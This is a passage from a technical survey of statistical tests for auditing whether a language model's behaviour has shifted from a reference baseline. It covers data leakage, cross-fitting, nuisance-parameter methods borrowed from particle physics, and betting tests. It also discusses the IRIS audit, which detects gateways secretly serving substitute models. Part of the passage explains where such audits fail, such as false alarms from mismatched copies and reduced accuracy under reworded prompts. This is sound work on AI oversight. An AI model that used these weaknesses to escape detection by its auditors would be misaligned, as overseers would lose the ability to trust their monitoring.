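An auditor can also leak information by making choices after looking at the held-out results. Liu, Lu and colleagues warn that choosing a kernel on the data used for the test leads to false alarms "far too often". If an auditor tries ten classifiers and reports the best held-out accuracy, the false-alarm rate can reach 40%, although it will be lower if the classifiers make similar mistakes. Stopping training when held-out accuracy peaks is a less obvious form of the same error. The simplest remedy is to make all such choices on a third portion of the data, the validation set, and use the held-out portion only once.

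Some methods instead use the same data to choose a test and to run it, then correct the p-value for the choice. On an artificial problem, Liu, Lu and colleagues compared one of these methods with a plain split that used 10 observations to weight the kernels and 200 to test. The split had 79% power, compared with 6% for the corrected method, which used all 210 observations for both steps. The corrected method did worse partly because it requires a less precise estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy.

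Reusing one reference sample for many audits is harder to avoid, because the baseline may no longer be running. Suppose a system passes 80% of the time but passed 82% in a reference sample of 1,000. Each time an auditor compares that sample with 1,000 fresh answers from the unchanged system at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is 23%. The rate is still 5% on average across all the reference samples the auditor might have drawn, but this auditor keeps reusing an unlucky one. An equally unlucky reference sample of 5,000 would lower the rate to 14%. Testing the same system repeatedly over time adds a separate problem, which betting tests address. The calibration must also allow for the reference sample's own randomness. Lei calculates that with a reference sample five times the size of the monitored one, ignoring this randomness would raise the false alarm rate of a 5% test to about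 7%.

The auditor may also learn from earlier audits which features separate this particular reference sample well from others. Choosing features that way amounts to selecting them on the held-out data. Collecting fresh reference outputs for every audit solves both problems. If that is impossible, the auditor can set aside part of the reference sample and use it only to confirm an alarm.

Unlike all these leaks, collection artefacts cannot be prevented by holding data out. Suppose the auditor collected the reference answers with a limit of 500 tokens and the monitored answers with a limit of 1,000, so 5% of reference answers stop mid-sentence. A classifier that uses only this difference can reach 52.5% accuracy, and about 2,500 held-out outputs will usually be enough for an alarm. The difference is real and appears in both halves of the data, but the auditor's software causes it. Dates in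 the answers and stripped line breaks have the same effect. The best remedy is to query both systems in alternation, on the same days and through the same code. If the reference sample is old, the auditor can cut all answers to the shorter limit, mask dates and apply the same formatting to both samples. The auditor can also collect two samples from the baseline on different days and test them against each other. If that test keeps raising alarms, the collection procedure needs repair. The next section covers the separate problem of reference samples that misrepresent the baseline however large they grow.

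### Testing on the training data

Careful splitting protects the false-alarm rate but reduces power. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) measured this loss for the New Physics Learning Machine, which calculates its likelihood-ratio statistic on the same events that trained its network. In a variant, the network trained on half of the monitored events and the statistic used the other half. Power fell to about that of a version that ignored half of the events.

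The network fits random fluctuations in its training events, which raises the statistic when it is calculated on those events. New events have different fluctuations, so if nothing has shifted, the fitted distribution describes them worse than the baseline does, and the statistic is typically negative. A real shift raises the statistic on both training and new events, by an amount that grows with the number of events used to calculate it. If the events are split evenly between training and evaluation, only half of them contribute to the statistic calculated on new events.

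An analyst who tests on the training data needs to know how large the test statistic can get by chance. For many classical models, Wilks' theorem implies that if nothing has shifted, twice the maximised log-likelihood ratio follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the model has free parameters. With 96 parameters, the average is 96 and the 5% threshold is about 120. Where the theorem applies, the analyst would not need simulations to find this threshold.

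Lei explains why the theorem fails for neural networks. It assumes that the data can pin down every parameter, that no parameter lies at the edge of its permitted range, that the likelihood is close to quadratic around its maximum, and that there are few parameters relative to the information in the data. Take a network with a single hidden neuron,

g(x) = b + w s(ux + v),

where g is the fitted log ratio and s is a smooth step from 0 to 1. If nothing has shifted, the right answer is g = 0, which requires b = 0 and w = 0. But then u and v, which set the position and steepness of the step, have no effect, so no amount of data can determine them. In a finite sample, training can move the step to wherever the largest chance fluctuation happens to be, and a count of parameters doesn't capture the effect of this search. Limits on the weights also push some of them to the edge of their range, and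 training may stop before the likelihood reaches its maximum.

In *Learning Multivariate New Physics*, D'Agnolo, Grosso and colleagues (2021) use the chi-squared distribution to judge how flexible a network the data can support. They reason that if the test statistic's distribution departs from chi-squared, the network is responding to sparsely populated regions where a few events can dominate the fit. They therefore choose the network's size and weight limit using only simulated baseline data, before looking at the real data.

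Their illustration has one variable, about 2,000 monitored events and 20,000 reference events. They began with a network of three hidden neurons, which has ten parameters, and trained it on many simulated data sets with no shift. With a very high weight limit, the statistic kept rising even after hundreds of thousands of training rounds. At limits of about 30 and below, it settled. They then lowered the limit until, at 7, the statistic's distribution matched a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom. They chose the highest limit that passed this test because a higher limit lets the network represent a wider range of shifts. They rejected a network with ten hidden neurons and 31 parameters because it didn't match its chi-squared distribution at any limit.

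The highest acceptable weight limit also depends on the size of the reference sample. In a problem with five variables, the limit was stable when the reference sample was at least ten times as large as the monitored one, and dropped abruptly when it was smaller than that. D'Agnolo and colleagues call the procedure for choosing the limit heuristic, but it has the major advantage that knowledge of the monitored data cannot influence the choice.

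Lei objects that the same setting now controls both what the network can detect and whether the p-value is correct. The match can also be sensitive to small changes in the weight limit. In an earlier study of a five-variable problem, changing the limit's second digit appreciably altered the statistic's distribution. With held-out data, the classifier's size affects only the test's power, and an auditor can choose that size by cross-validation within the training data.

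### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting keeps the evaluation on unseen data but gives every output a turn in it. Leaving aside the adjustments for uncertain simulation settings, Lei's version works as follows:

1. Divide the monitored events at random into ten folds, and do the same with the reference sample.
2. For each fold, train a network on the other nine to estimate the log ratio g.
3. Add up g over the monitored events in the fold that was left out, and subtract the total to be expected if nothing has shifted, which the reference events in that fold provide.
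4. Add the ten results and divide by their estimated standard deviation. At the 5% level, report a shift if this number, Z, exceeds 1.645.

The subtraction in step 3 gives the test more power than a fixed threshold would. If nothing has shifted, the expected value of the ordinary log-likelihood ratio on held-out events is minus the average of e^g − 1 − g, multiplied by the number of events. For values of g around 0.1 in size, that is about −0.005 per event, or −10 for 2,000 events. If a test compares the ratio with zero, a real shift has to offset this deficit before the test can detect it. Lei's statistic avoids this problem because its average is close to zero when nothing has shifted.

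The standard deviation is difficult because the fold results depend on each other. The events in each fold help train the networks that score the other nine. A case with two folds and one measurement, answer length, shows how strong this dependence can be. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in average length between monitored and reference outputs in folds 1 and 2. A simple classifier scores an output by multiplying its length by the difference found in training. Its result is then d₂ × d₁ on fold 1 and d₁ × d₂ on fold 2. These are equal, so their sum has twice the variance that independent results would give. Lei finds the same doubling for linear models with any number of folds. If Z is roughly normal, ignoring the doubling raises the false-alarm rate of a 5% test to about 12%.

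The dependence fades if the classifier is stable. When the true difference in length between the systems, δ, is large, both training folds give a difference close to δ, and the results are close to δd₁ and δd₂, which are nearly independent. Lei's general condition is that replacing one training event must change the score of a typical event by an amount that is small compared with σ/√N, where σ is the typical size of the scores and N is the expected number of monitored events. With 2,000 events, one replacement must change the scores by much less than 1/45 of their usual size. Under this condition, Z approaches a standard normal distribution as the data grow, and the ordinary p-value is valid. The proof builds on a central limit theorem for cross-validation from *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020).

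The condition tends to fail when nothing has shifted, which is when the false-alarm rate depends on it. The classifier then has only noise to learn. An average difference that is pure noise is about 1/√N, and replacing one event changes it by about 1/N. The change relative to the size of the scores is therefore about 1/√N, but it should be much smaller.

In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) prove that a similar failure occurs when cross-validation compares two learning methods. They compare two versions of the lasso, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, with slightly different penalties. Each version is stable, and cross-validation gives a valid confidence interval for its error. But the difference between the two errors shrinks so fast as data accumulate that a single training example's influence never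 becomes negligible relative to it, so intervals for the difference can be wrong at any sample size. A classifier two-sample test also measures a difference, the classifier's advantage over guessing, that vanishes under the null hypothesis.

Lei adds a term to the variance to account for the dependence between folds. In general, no formula can estimate the variance of the fold results without bias from those results alone, so the term uses how much each fitted network would change if its training events changed slightly. No theorem covers the corrected test yet, and the case for it rests on simulations.

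In the one-variable simulations, the baseline produced about 2,000 events. Lei tried a small neural network and a penalised sum of smooth curves and narrow bumps, each on 400 unshifted data sets in each of 11 settings. With the correction, the 22 false-alarm rates ranged from 3.0% to 7.0% at a nominal 5%. Each rate had a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so one as high as 7.0% among 22 is unremarkable. Without the correction, the network's rate was between 1.5 and 2 times the nominal rate. A second problem used five measurements on pairs of particles, with about 8,700 monitored events and 43,500 reference events, and a network with 96 parameters. The false-alarm rates were 3.5% to 5.75% with the correction and 9% to 11% without it. The corrected rates stayed between 4.0% and 6.5% when Lei varied the weight limit and the length of training, so the analyst can choose both to increase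 power.

The results on power are mixed. For a new particle appearing as a narrow peak, the median Z with cross-fitting was 2.8, against 3.9 in the published results of the New Physics Learning Machine. For a broad distortion of the whole distribution, it was 7.0 against 5.1. In one variable, the older method did better on a broad excess of 180 events (1.9 against 1.2), and the two methods did about equally well on a pair of narrow peaks. Lei trained the five-variable network for 3,000 rounds, whereas the older method used at least 500,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cross-fitting. It does show that testing on the training data isn't always more powerful.

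An auditor of language models could use Lei's correction with a simple classifier on fixed embeddings, because the necessary derivatives are easy to compute there, though not for a large fine-tuned network. A permutation test is the alternative, but shuffling the stored scores is no longer enough, because every score depends on the labels in the other folds. The auditor has to shuffle the labels within prompts, keep each prompt in one fold and repeat the entire cross-fitting for every shuffle. With ten folds and 999 shuffles, this requires training 10,000 classifiers. Lei's networks took about three seconds each on one graphics processor, so at that speed the test would take a little over eight hours.

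## Errors in the reference and in simulated deviations

The tests described so far assume that the reference outputs come from the baseline system. Auditors often cannot arrange this, because the provider may have retired the old version or never have given outsiders access to it. The auditor then runs a copy of the model on other hardware. If the copy's answers differ slightly from the baseline's, a classifier can learn that difference as readily as a real shift, and the test will report a deviation in a system that nobody has changed.

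Suppose the mismatch is harmless and so faint that a trained classifier distinguishes the copy's answers from the unchanged system's with a true accuracy of only 50.5%. By the power formula for accuracy tests, a test at a nominal 5% level raises a false alarm in about 9% of runs with 1,000 held-out outputs, 26% with 10,000 and 94% with 100,000. The rate rises because the accuracy needed for an alarm falls towards 50% as the sample grows, from 52.6% to 50.8% to 50.3% at these sizes. With a large enough sample, the required accuracy is so far below 50.5%, relative to sampling error, that an alarm is almost certain.

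Collecting more reference outputs doesn't help, because they only describe the copy more precisely. More training data can make matters worse by helping the classifier learn the mismatch. A tolerance, like the one in Richter and colleagues' audits, can prevent these alarms, but it also hides any kind of real shift smaller than the tolerance.

### Self-hosted copies and harmless settings

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) measured how much two copies of one model can differ. Its audit, IRIS, is meant to detect when a gateway, a company that resells access to many models, secretly serves a cheaper model than the one advertised. IRIS requests short strings of random digits or bits, because each model has its own biases when generating them. A random forest then learns to recognise each model from statistics of these strings.

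In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, running on their own machines with the same model accessed through a gateway. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random response from one source above a random response from the other, so 0.5 means guessing. For strings of eight digits, a single response gave an AUROC of 0.95, and eight responses together separated the two sources almost perfectly. The local copy produced 34 different strings in 120 attempts, while the gateway produced 97 in 100. They attribute this to the local software, which stored the weights at lower precision and drew only from the most probable tokens. With the larger Qwen3-32B, however, the local copy gave the more varied answers (82 different strings in 120 attempts, against 29 in 100), so an auditor could not have corrected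 for the mismatch with one general rule.

Numerical precision alone can have a large effect. When Qwen3 models were stored in 4 bits per number instead of 16, the share of random 16-bit strings that looked atypical of the original was 35% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 74% at 1.7 billion and 100% at 4 billion. About 5% of genuine responses should exceed the threshold used. Random strings are an unusually sensitive probe, so an auditor who compares ordinary answers may see much smaller differences.

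Using another provider's outputs as the reference is no safer. Zhang and colleagues sent the same requests to several providers of the same three open models, and could distinguish 14 of 15 provider pairs. In the remaining pair, both providers used 16-bit formats. Two providers that both advertised 8-bit precision for Mistral NeMo were perfectly distinguishable, so matching the advertised precision doesn't guarantee matching outputs.

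The tests measured how often IRIS raises an alarm when the model is the same but its settings have changed. Each audit used 80 queries and a 1% significance level. IRIS also used the share of atypical responses to estimate a lower bound on how much of the traffic went to another model.

| What the audited endpoint served | Audits that raised an alarm | Estimated share of traffic replaced |
|---|---|---|
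| Same model, same settings | 0% | 1% |
| Same model, neighbouring temperature | 8% | 4% |
| Same model, temperature raised to 1.5 or 2.0 | 30% | 11% |
| Same model, temperature zero | 60% | 30% |
| Same model, different reasoning effort | 61% | 14% |
| Different model | 78% | 53% |

The paper's main text claims that IRIS "does not false-flag honest retunes", citing the estimates of 4% and 53%. The claim holds only for small temperature changes, and even then the alarm rate is eight times the nominal level. Changing the reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem before answering, raised an alarm in 61% of audits. An alarm is therefore only 1.3 times as likely after a change of model as after a change of effort. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, began 41% of its digit strings with 274 at minimal effort and 8% at high effort.

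Zhang and colleagues reply that customers can see reasoning effort in the number of tokens they pay for, and that a gateway earns nothing by changing the temperature. This is a fair defence for an audit of billing fraud. But when an auditor is checking whether behaviour has shifted from a reference sample, the reference copy may be the one with the wrong setting. The estimated share is more informative than the alarm here, since 14% and 53% are far apart.

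### Fitting the baseline's uncertainty

Particle physicists almost always work with an imperfect reference, because their simulations depend on quantities known only approximately, such as how accurately a detector measures momentum. *Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine* (D'Agnolo, Grosso and colleagues, 2021) extends the New Physics Learning Machine to allow for this. It describes each source of error with a nuisance parameter, a quantity that changes the reference but is not what the test is meant to detect. The null hypothesis becomes that the data came from the reference at some plausible value of the nuisance parameters, ν.

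What counts as plausible comes from an auxiliary measurement, made on separate data, which typically gives each parameter a best estimate and a standard deviation. The scale is chosen so that the best estimate is ν = 0. Let L(g, ν) be the likelihood of the monitored data when the baseline has setting ν and a network g describes the shift, and let A(ν) be the likelihood of the auxiliary measurement. The test statistic is

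t = 2 ln [ max over g and ν of L(g, ν) A(ν) / max over ν of L(0, ν) A(ν) ].

Both the numerator and the denominator can adjust the baseline, but only the numerator can add a shift. A large t therefore means that no plausible adjustment explains the data nearly as well as a shift does. For computation, the method measures both fits against the unadjusted baseline, L(0, 0) A(0), which gives

t = τ − Δ.

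Here τ is the improvement from fitting the shift and the nuisance parameters together, and Δ is the improvement from fitting the nuisance parameters alone.

For example, suppose an auditor measures only average answer length, and the monitored system's answers are 5 words longer than those of the auditor's copy, with a standard error of 1 word. Earlier comparisons suggest that harmless differences between copy and provider have a standard deviation of 4 words. If the auditor ignored these differences, the statistic would be 5² = 25, which is very strong evidence of a shift. With a nuisance parameter for the harmless difference, τ is still 25, because a shift of 5 words fits the data perfectly. But a harmless difference of 4.7 words fits almost as well, so Δ is 23.5. Subtracting Δ from τ gives t = 1.5 and a p-value of about 0.22.

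More answers from the monitored system would hardly change this. Even if the auditor knew the 5-word difference exactly, t would be only (5/4)² = 1.6. To tell whether the length has shifted, the auditor needs a better measurement of the harmless difference.

For whole distributions, the method has to know how each nuisance parameter changes the probability of every possible event. It writes this as a ratio r(z; ν), the density at setting ν divided by the density at ν = 0, and approximates its logarithm by

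ln r(z; ν) ≈ ν δ₁(z) + ½ν² δ₂(z).

The functions δ₁ and δ₂ are small neural networks trained as part of a classifier that separates simulations at different settings. The full procedure is:

1. Choose the size and weight limit of the network g on simulated baseline data, as described in the previous section, without nuisance parameters.
2. Simulate the baseline at several values of ν and learn r.
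3. Fit ν alone to the monitored data and the auxiliary measurement, which gives Δ.
4. Fit g and ν together, which gives τ.
5. Compare t = τ − Δ with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as g has parameters.

Step 4 uses an extended version of the earlier training objective:

τ = 2 max over g and ν of [ Σ_monitored (g(z) + ln r(z; ν)) − (N₀/N_R) Σ_reference (e^(g(z)) r(z; ν) − 1) + ln(A(ν)/A(0)) ].

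The reference sample comes only from the central setting, ν = 0, because r converts it to any other setting. Step 5 works only if the distribution of t is the same for every value of ν. Otherwise the analyst would have to simulate each plausible value separately and report the largest p-value. Wilks' theorem guarantees that the distribution is the same in large samples, but with a neural network this depends on the choices made in step 1, so the method has the weakness that Lei criticised.

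D'Agnolo and colleagues checked the method on a one-variable problem, an exponential distribution with about 2,000 expected events. One nuisance parameter changed the total number of events and another stretched the measurement scale. The network had 13 parameters, so t should average 13 and exceed 22 in 5% of unshifted data sets. Ignoring a scale error of 15% would raise the average to about 60 and trigger an alarm for almost every unshifted data set.

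They tried uncertainties of 5%, 10% and 15%, with the true parameters either at their central values or one standard deviation away, for a total of 15 settings. In each setting, they simulated 100 unshifted data sets and compared the statistic with the chi-squared distribution using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Subtracting Δ raised the p-value from below 0.00001 in every setting to between 0.08 and 0.88, so the test no longer found a clear mismatch. This is good evidence that the correction removes most of the error, although 100 data sets are too few to determine the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points.

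The method works less well when the uncertainty is large. At 60%, a linear approximation to ln r was no longer accurate enough, and a quadratic one restored the match only when the scale was too low. When the scale was too high, some events landed above 13, although the largest value in the reference sample was about 11. The network flagged them as a new phenomenon, and t reached 217 in one unshifted data set. One could exclude sparsely covered regions or simulate more events there. D'Agnolo and colleagues excluded part of the data in a five-variable problem for a related reason. With a 3% uncertainty in momentum, events from a nearby peak spilled into the region under study and made the uncertainty there unmanageable.

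Allowing for nuisance parameters reduces a test's power only for shifts that resemble their effects. In the one-variable problem, changing the scale cannot produce a narrow peak, and uncertainty in the scale hardly affected the power to detect two such peaks. A broad excess in the tail looks like a stretched scale, and the power to detect it fell considerably as the uncertainty grew. A test designed for that excess lost about the same proportion of its power, so the loss is not specific to the neural network. A tolerance, by contrast, makes the test less sensitive to every kind of shift.

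An error in the auxiliary measurement can still cause a false alarm. When D'Agnolo and colleagues biased the measured scale by five standard deviations and left the monitored data unshifted, the median result was between 2.9σ and 3.5σ, depending on the true parameters. They regard this as an advantage, because new physics in the auxiliary data might show up this way. An auditor would get a false alarm with a typical p-value of 0.002 or less. If the same shift affects the reference and the monitored data equally, the method cannot detect it.

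### What an auditor would need

To use this method on a language model, an auditor needs a list of harmless differences, a way to produce outputs under each of them, and independent evidence of their likely size. Temperature fits the method well. With β = 1/T, the probability of token i is proportional to exp(βz_i), where z_i is its raw score. For a small change from β₀ to β, the log ratio is therefore approximately

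ln r ≈ (β − β₀)(z_i − average z),

where the average weights each token by its probability. An auditor who runs a copy of the model can read off these scores, add the terms for all the tokens in an answer, and skip the simulations in step 2. Temperature zero is too far from ordinary settings for this approximation.

Numerical precision and reasoning effort usually come in a few fixed levels, so there are no small changes to approximate. The auditor can instead take the largest p-value across the permitted configurations. With three levels of precision and three of effort, the auditor collects nine reference samples, tests the monitored system against each, and raises an alarm only if all nine tests reject at the 5% level. If one of the nine matches the unchanged system, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, with no correction for multiple tests. This procedure has lower power, because a real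 shift has to be distinguishable from every permitted configuration.

Independent evidence about the settings could come from the provider's documentation, billed token counts or a period when both sides agree that the system was unchanged. It should not come from the answers under test, since a real shift might also have altered them.

Unlisted differences are a harder problem. The two providers of Mistral NeMo advertised the same precision, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap between them to the low-level software that runs the model, which no setting available to an outside auditor describes. Physicists face a similar difficulty with errors from unfinished theoretical calculations. They treat these errors like measured uncertainties, though D'Agnolo and colleagues acknowledge that this has no rigorous statistical interpretation. Collecting a large reference sample from the provider's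 own service while the trusted version is still running is usually better than modelling the errors of a copy later.

### Training on simulated deviations

An auditor can simulate a deviation before a real one occurs. For instance, the auditor might fine-tune a copy of the model to recommend a product, then train a classifier to tell the copy's answers from the baseline's. The classifier is ready before monitoring begins, and training it doesn't use up monitored outputs. Simulated deviations will never match a real one exactly, but this does much less harm than a mismatch in the baseline.

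Forré and Brenner (2026), in *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing*, give a construction that makes the difference clear. It needs simulations from the baseline and from a suspected alternative, but no formula for the probability of an output under either. The auditor trains a score function h, which is never negative and should be high for outputs that are more typical of the alternative. For each monitored output z, the auditor also draws K fresh outputs z₁, …, z_K from the baseline. The betting score is

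E = h(z) / [ (h(z) + h(z₁) + … + h(z_K)) / (K + 1) ],

the score of the monitored output divided by the average of all K + 1 scores. The auditor multiplies the wealth by this score, as in the other betting tests.

The bet is fair because, if nothing has shifted, z and the K simulations are K + 1 independent draws from one distribution. Each draw's share of the total score therefore has the same expected value. The shares add up to 1, so each expected share is 1/(K + 1), and multiplying by K + 1 gives an expected betting score of exactly 1. The argument requires only that h was fixed beforehand and that the total score is positive and finite.

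The average must include h(z). Suppose K = 1 and h is equally likely to be 1 or 3 for any baseline output. If the auditor divided h(z) by h(z₁) alone, the four equally likely results would be 1, 1, 3 and 1/3. These average 1.33, so wealth would grow on average without any shift. With h(z) included, the results are 1, 1, 1.5 and 0.5, which average 1.

A larger K lets the test detect a deviation from fewer monitored outputs but requires more baseline outputs. Suppose the baseline recommends a product in 1% of answers, the monitored system does so in 3%, and h is the exact density ratio. At an alarm threshold of 20, detection takes an average of about 560 monitored outputs with K = 1, 260 with K = 10, and 230 when K is very large. No fair bet can improve on 230 here, because the likelihood ratio gives the fastest average growth in log wealth.

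In the same example, detection depends on how accurately the auditor simulates the deviation. If the altered model used for training recommends products in 5% of answers instead of 3%, detection takes about 360 outputs with a large K. If it recommends them in 20%, the test almost never detects the shift. The classifier still identifies the right behaviour, but it was trained on such frequent recommendations that each answer without one reduces wealth too much, and log wealth falls by 0.12 per output. Betting only a tenth of the wealth each time brings the average wait back to about 230 outputs. The false-alarm rate stays below 5% in all these cases.

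Suppose the auditor simulates the deviation perfectly but has the wrong baseline. The auditor's copy recommends products in 1% of answers, while the provider's system has always done so in 2%. Log wealth then grows by about 0.002 per output, so a false alarm is certain, after about 1,500 outputs on average. Raising K doesn't help, because it only adds more outputs from the wrong copy. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore prioritise an accurate baseline over realistic deviations.

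### Transfer to unfamiliar deviations

A valid test is of little use if it detects only the deviations it was trained on. In their work on meta-learned kernels, Liu and colleagues assume that the training comparisons and the real one come from a common family. If that family were "uniform over all conceivable tasks", they note, training on other comparisons would not help. But if the two samples in every training comparison differ only in their averages, the method can learn to look for differences in averages, and then needs only a few real observations to identify which variables differ.

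The weighted kernels described in the previous section were more powerful than a single deep kernel that began from a learned starting point and adapted to the real data in a few training steps, since adjusting a whole network takes more data than choosing a few weights. But the weighted kernels' success on photographs is only weak evidence about unfamiliar deviations, because the practice comparisons used the same image collection.

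IRIS provides more direct evidence for language models. Zhang and colleagues mixed real responses from 17 commercial and open models to imitate a gateway that replaces part of its traffic. When 30% of responses came from a substitute that the classifier had seen in training, it detected the substitution with an average power of 85% using 80 queries. Removing the substitute from the training data lowered power to 78% and raised the false-alarm rate only from 2% to 3%. The classifier still works without the substitute because it mainly has to recognise what is atypical of the advertised model, which it can learn by contrast with the other models in the training data.

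Both power figures exclude pairs of models that the method could barely distinguish. When the substitute was in the training data, this excluded 54 of the 272 pairs. Many of these were closely related models, such as different sizes of Qwen3. An altered version of a model is even more closely related to the original, so these results may not hold for fine-tuning or hidden behaviours. The unfamiliar substitutes were also all complete models from the same marketplace, which makes them related tasks in Liu and colleagues' sense.

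Changing the prompt reduced accuracy more than changing the substitute did. Zhang and colleagues reworded the request for 16 random bits in four ways, for example as a series of coin tosses. Given eight responses, a classifier trained on the same wording identified which of six Qwen3 models had produced them at least 99% of the time. A classifier trained on the original wording was right only 50% to 75% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. An auditor who trains a detector on altered models should therefore collect the training outputs with the same prompts that the audit will use.

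## Learned and hand-chosen tests compared on known distributions

When researchers generate both samples themselves, they know exactly how the distributions differ and can calculate how well the best possible test would do. Comparing learned and hand-chosen tests on these samples shows how much extra data a classifier needs when the analyst could have specified the shift in advance, and which shifts a hand-chosen test misses however much data it has.

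### A shift in the average

Suppose the length of a system's answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 words. The baseline's answers average 200 words and the monitored system's average 205. The shift is δ = 0.1 standard deviations. An auditor who suspects longer answers compares the two averages. With N outputs in all, half from each system, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 2/√N standard deviations. For 80% power at the 5% level, δ must be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, so

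N = 4 × 2.487² / δ² ≈ 2,500.

The best classifier flags every answer longer than 202.5 words as "monitored". Its accuracy is Φ(δ/2). The normal curve has height 1/√(2π) at its peak, so for a small shift

accuracy ≈ ½ + δ / (2√(2π)),

which is 52.0% here. By the power formula for accuracy tests, an advantage of γ over chance requires about 2.487²/(4γ²) held-out outputs when γ is small. Substituting γ = δ/(2√(2π)) gives

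N = 2π × 2.487² / δ² ≈ 3,900.

The classifier therefore needs 2π/4 = π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many outputs as the test on the averages, even without any training. It needs more because its threshold gives a 203-word answer the same weight as a 350-word one. If the auditor also uses half of the outputs for training, the total doubles to about 7,800, which is π times as many as the test on the averages needs.

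The classifier's disadvantage shrinks under two changes to the setup. With a single variable, the classifier has to learn little more than which system writes longer answers, so it doesn't need half of the data for training. If it trains on a third instead, it needs about 2.4 times as much data as the test on the averages, down from 3.1 times, at almost the same power. The test on the averages also assumed that the direction of the shift was known. If the auditor has to look for shorter answers as well as longer ones, the critical value rises from 1.645 to 1.96 and the test needs 27% more data. The classifier's requirement stays the same because it learns the direction in training.

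### Many variables at once

Kim and colleagues worked out the same comparison for outputs with many measurements, such as embeddings. Their hand-chosen test is Hotelling's test, the standard way to compare the averages of several variables together. Its statistic is

T = (difference in averages)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (difference in averages),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how the variables move together. If the variables are uncorrelated, T is simply the sum of the squared differences, each divided by that variable's variance. The learned test uses Fisher's linear classifier, which builds a weighted sum of the variables from the same ingredients and puts its threshold halfway between the two groups.

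Let ρ² be the value of T for the true averages, d the number of variables and n the total number of outputs, half of them from each system. For faint shifts, the two tests have approximately the following power:

Hotelling's test: Φ( nρ²/√(32d) − z )

accuracy of Fisher's classifier: Φ( nρ²/√(32πd) − z )

As before, z is 1.645 at the 5% level. In both formulas the required sample grows in proportion to √d/ρ², and no test can improve on that rate in the worst case. This is surprising because learning to classify individual outputs well takes a sample that grows with d rather than √d.

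The formulas differ only by a factor of √π ≈ 1.77, so the accuracy test needs at least 1.77 times as many outputs. This minimum applies when the samples are equal in size and the auditor trains on half of the data, and other proportions make the multiple larger. Ramdas and colleagues found the same rate in 2016, but they took the variance of the accuracy to be twice its true value, so their formulas imply a multiple of 2.5.

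The multiple is π for one variable and √π for many, although the loss of signal is the same in both cases. Thresholding reduces the signal to √(2/π), or 80%, and splitting the data in half reduces it to √½, or 71%. Together they reduce it to 1/√π, or 56%. With one variable, the signal grows with the square root of the sample size, so making up the loss takes π times the data. With many variables, the signal grows in proportion to the sample size, because more data also improves the direction that the classifier has learned, and √π times the data is enough.

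These results assume the idealised case described earlier, with normal distributions and a very faint shift. They also assume that both systems have the same known covariance matrix and that the number of variables grows in proportion to the sample size. Kim and colleagues checked the formulas with 200 outputs from each system and 200 variables, repeating each simulation 500 times. The measured power closely matched the predictions, especially for faint shifts. The formulas describe large samples. In smaller samples, the coarseness of accuracy that Rosenblatt and colleagues noted reduces the test's power further.

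The assumption of a known covariance matrix favours Hotelling's test. An auditor normally has to estimate the matrix from the outputs, and the estimate becomes unstable when there are nearly as many variables as outputs. The power of Hotelling's test then falls towards its false-alarm rate. With more variables than outputs, as in an audit with 500 outputs and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, the auditor cannot compute the statistic. Statisticians avoid this problem by ignoring the correlations and dividing each squared difference by that variable's own variance. A classifier that makes the same simplification is known as naive Bayes. Kim and colleagues found that the multiple between these two simplified tests is again 1.77.

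The classifier does relatively better when extreme values are common. A few very long answers can greatly increase the variance of an average, but each counts as only one verdict in a test of accuracy. Kim and colleagues extended their formula to Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. At five degrees of freedom, the multiple falls from 1.77 to about 1.44 if the test on the averages keeps its power.

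A learned test can avoid both losses. In the example of answer lengths, the ideal classifier's log odds are a linear function of length, so comparing average log odds is the same as comparing average lengths, and the factor of π/2 disappears. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) also avoids the loss from splitting the data. It fits Fisher's classifier to all the data and measures how far the fitted probabilities depart from the overall share of monitored outputs. For large samples and faint shifts, this test has the same power as Hotelling's. In simulations, tests based on the same classifier's accuracy had less power, whether they measured accuracy on training or held-out data. Every test in that comparison used a permutation threshold, so the difference in power comes from the test statistics.

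### A shift that no single variable reveals

Suppose the auditor gives each answer two scores, one for length and one for formality, and rescales them so that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the baseline, the two scores are independent. In the monitored system, each score has the same distribution as in the baseline, but their correlation is 0.5, so long answers tend to be formal and short ones casual.

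Neither a test on length alone nor a test on formality alone can detect this shift. Even with a million outputs, each would report a shift only 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. Hotelling's test and Fisher's classifier also fail, because they detect only differences in averages, and the averages here are equal.

A classifier that considers the scores jointly can detect the shift with a simple rule, which is to flag an answer as "monitored" if both scores are above average or both are below. For two normal variables with correlation r, this happens with probability

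½ + arcsin(r)/π.

The rule is right on half of the baseline outputs and two-thirds of the monitored ones, so its accuracy is 58.3%, and about 220 held-out outputs give 80% power at the 5% level. The classifier also needs training outputs to learn the rule. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) points out that a classifier test can have power against any kind of difference, provided the trained classifier comes close to the best possible one.

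A hand-chosen test for the correlation again needs less data than the classifier. The product of the two scores averages 0 in the baseline and 0.5 in the monitored system, and comparing these averages takes roughly 110 outputs in all. The classifier's only advantage here is that the auditor doesn't have to suspect the correlation in advance.

This advantage grows with the number of measurements. With 100 features, an auditor could test the correlation of all 4,950 pairs. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% would require a significance level of about 0.001% for each test, which raises the required sample roughly fourfold but is still feasible. However, a shift may involve three features that are pairwise independent, so the auditor would also have to test groups of three, of which there are 161,700. A classifier has to search the same combinations, so it needs more training data as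 features are added, but the auditor doesn't have to list the combinations.

### Five hand-chosen tests on artificial and simulated data

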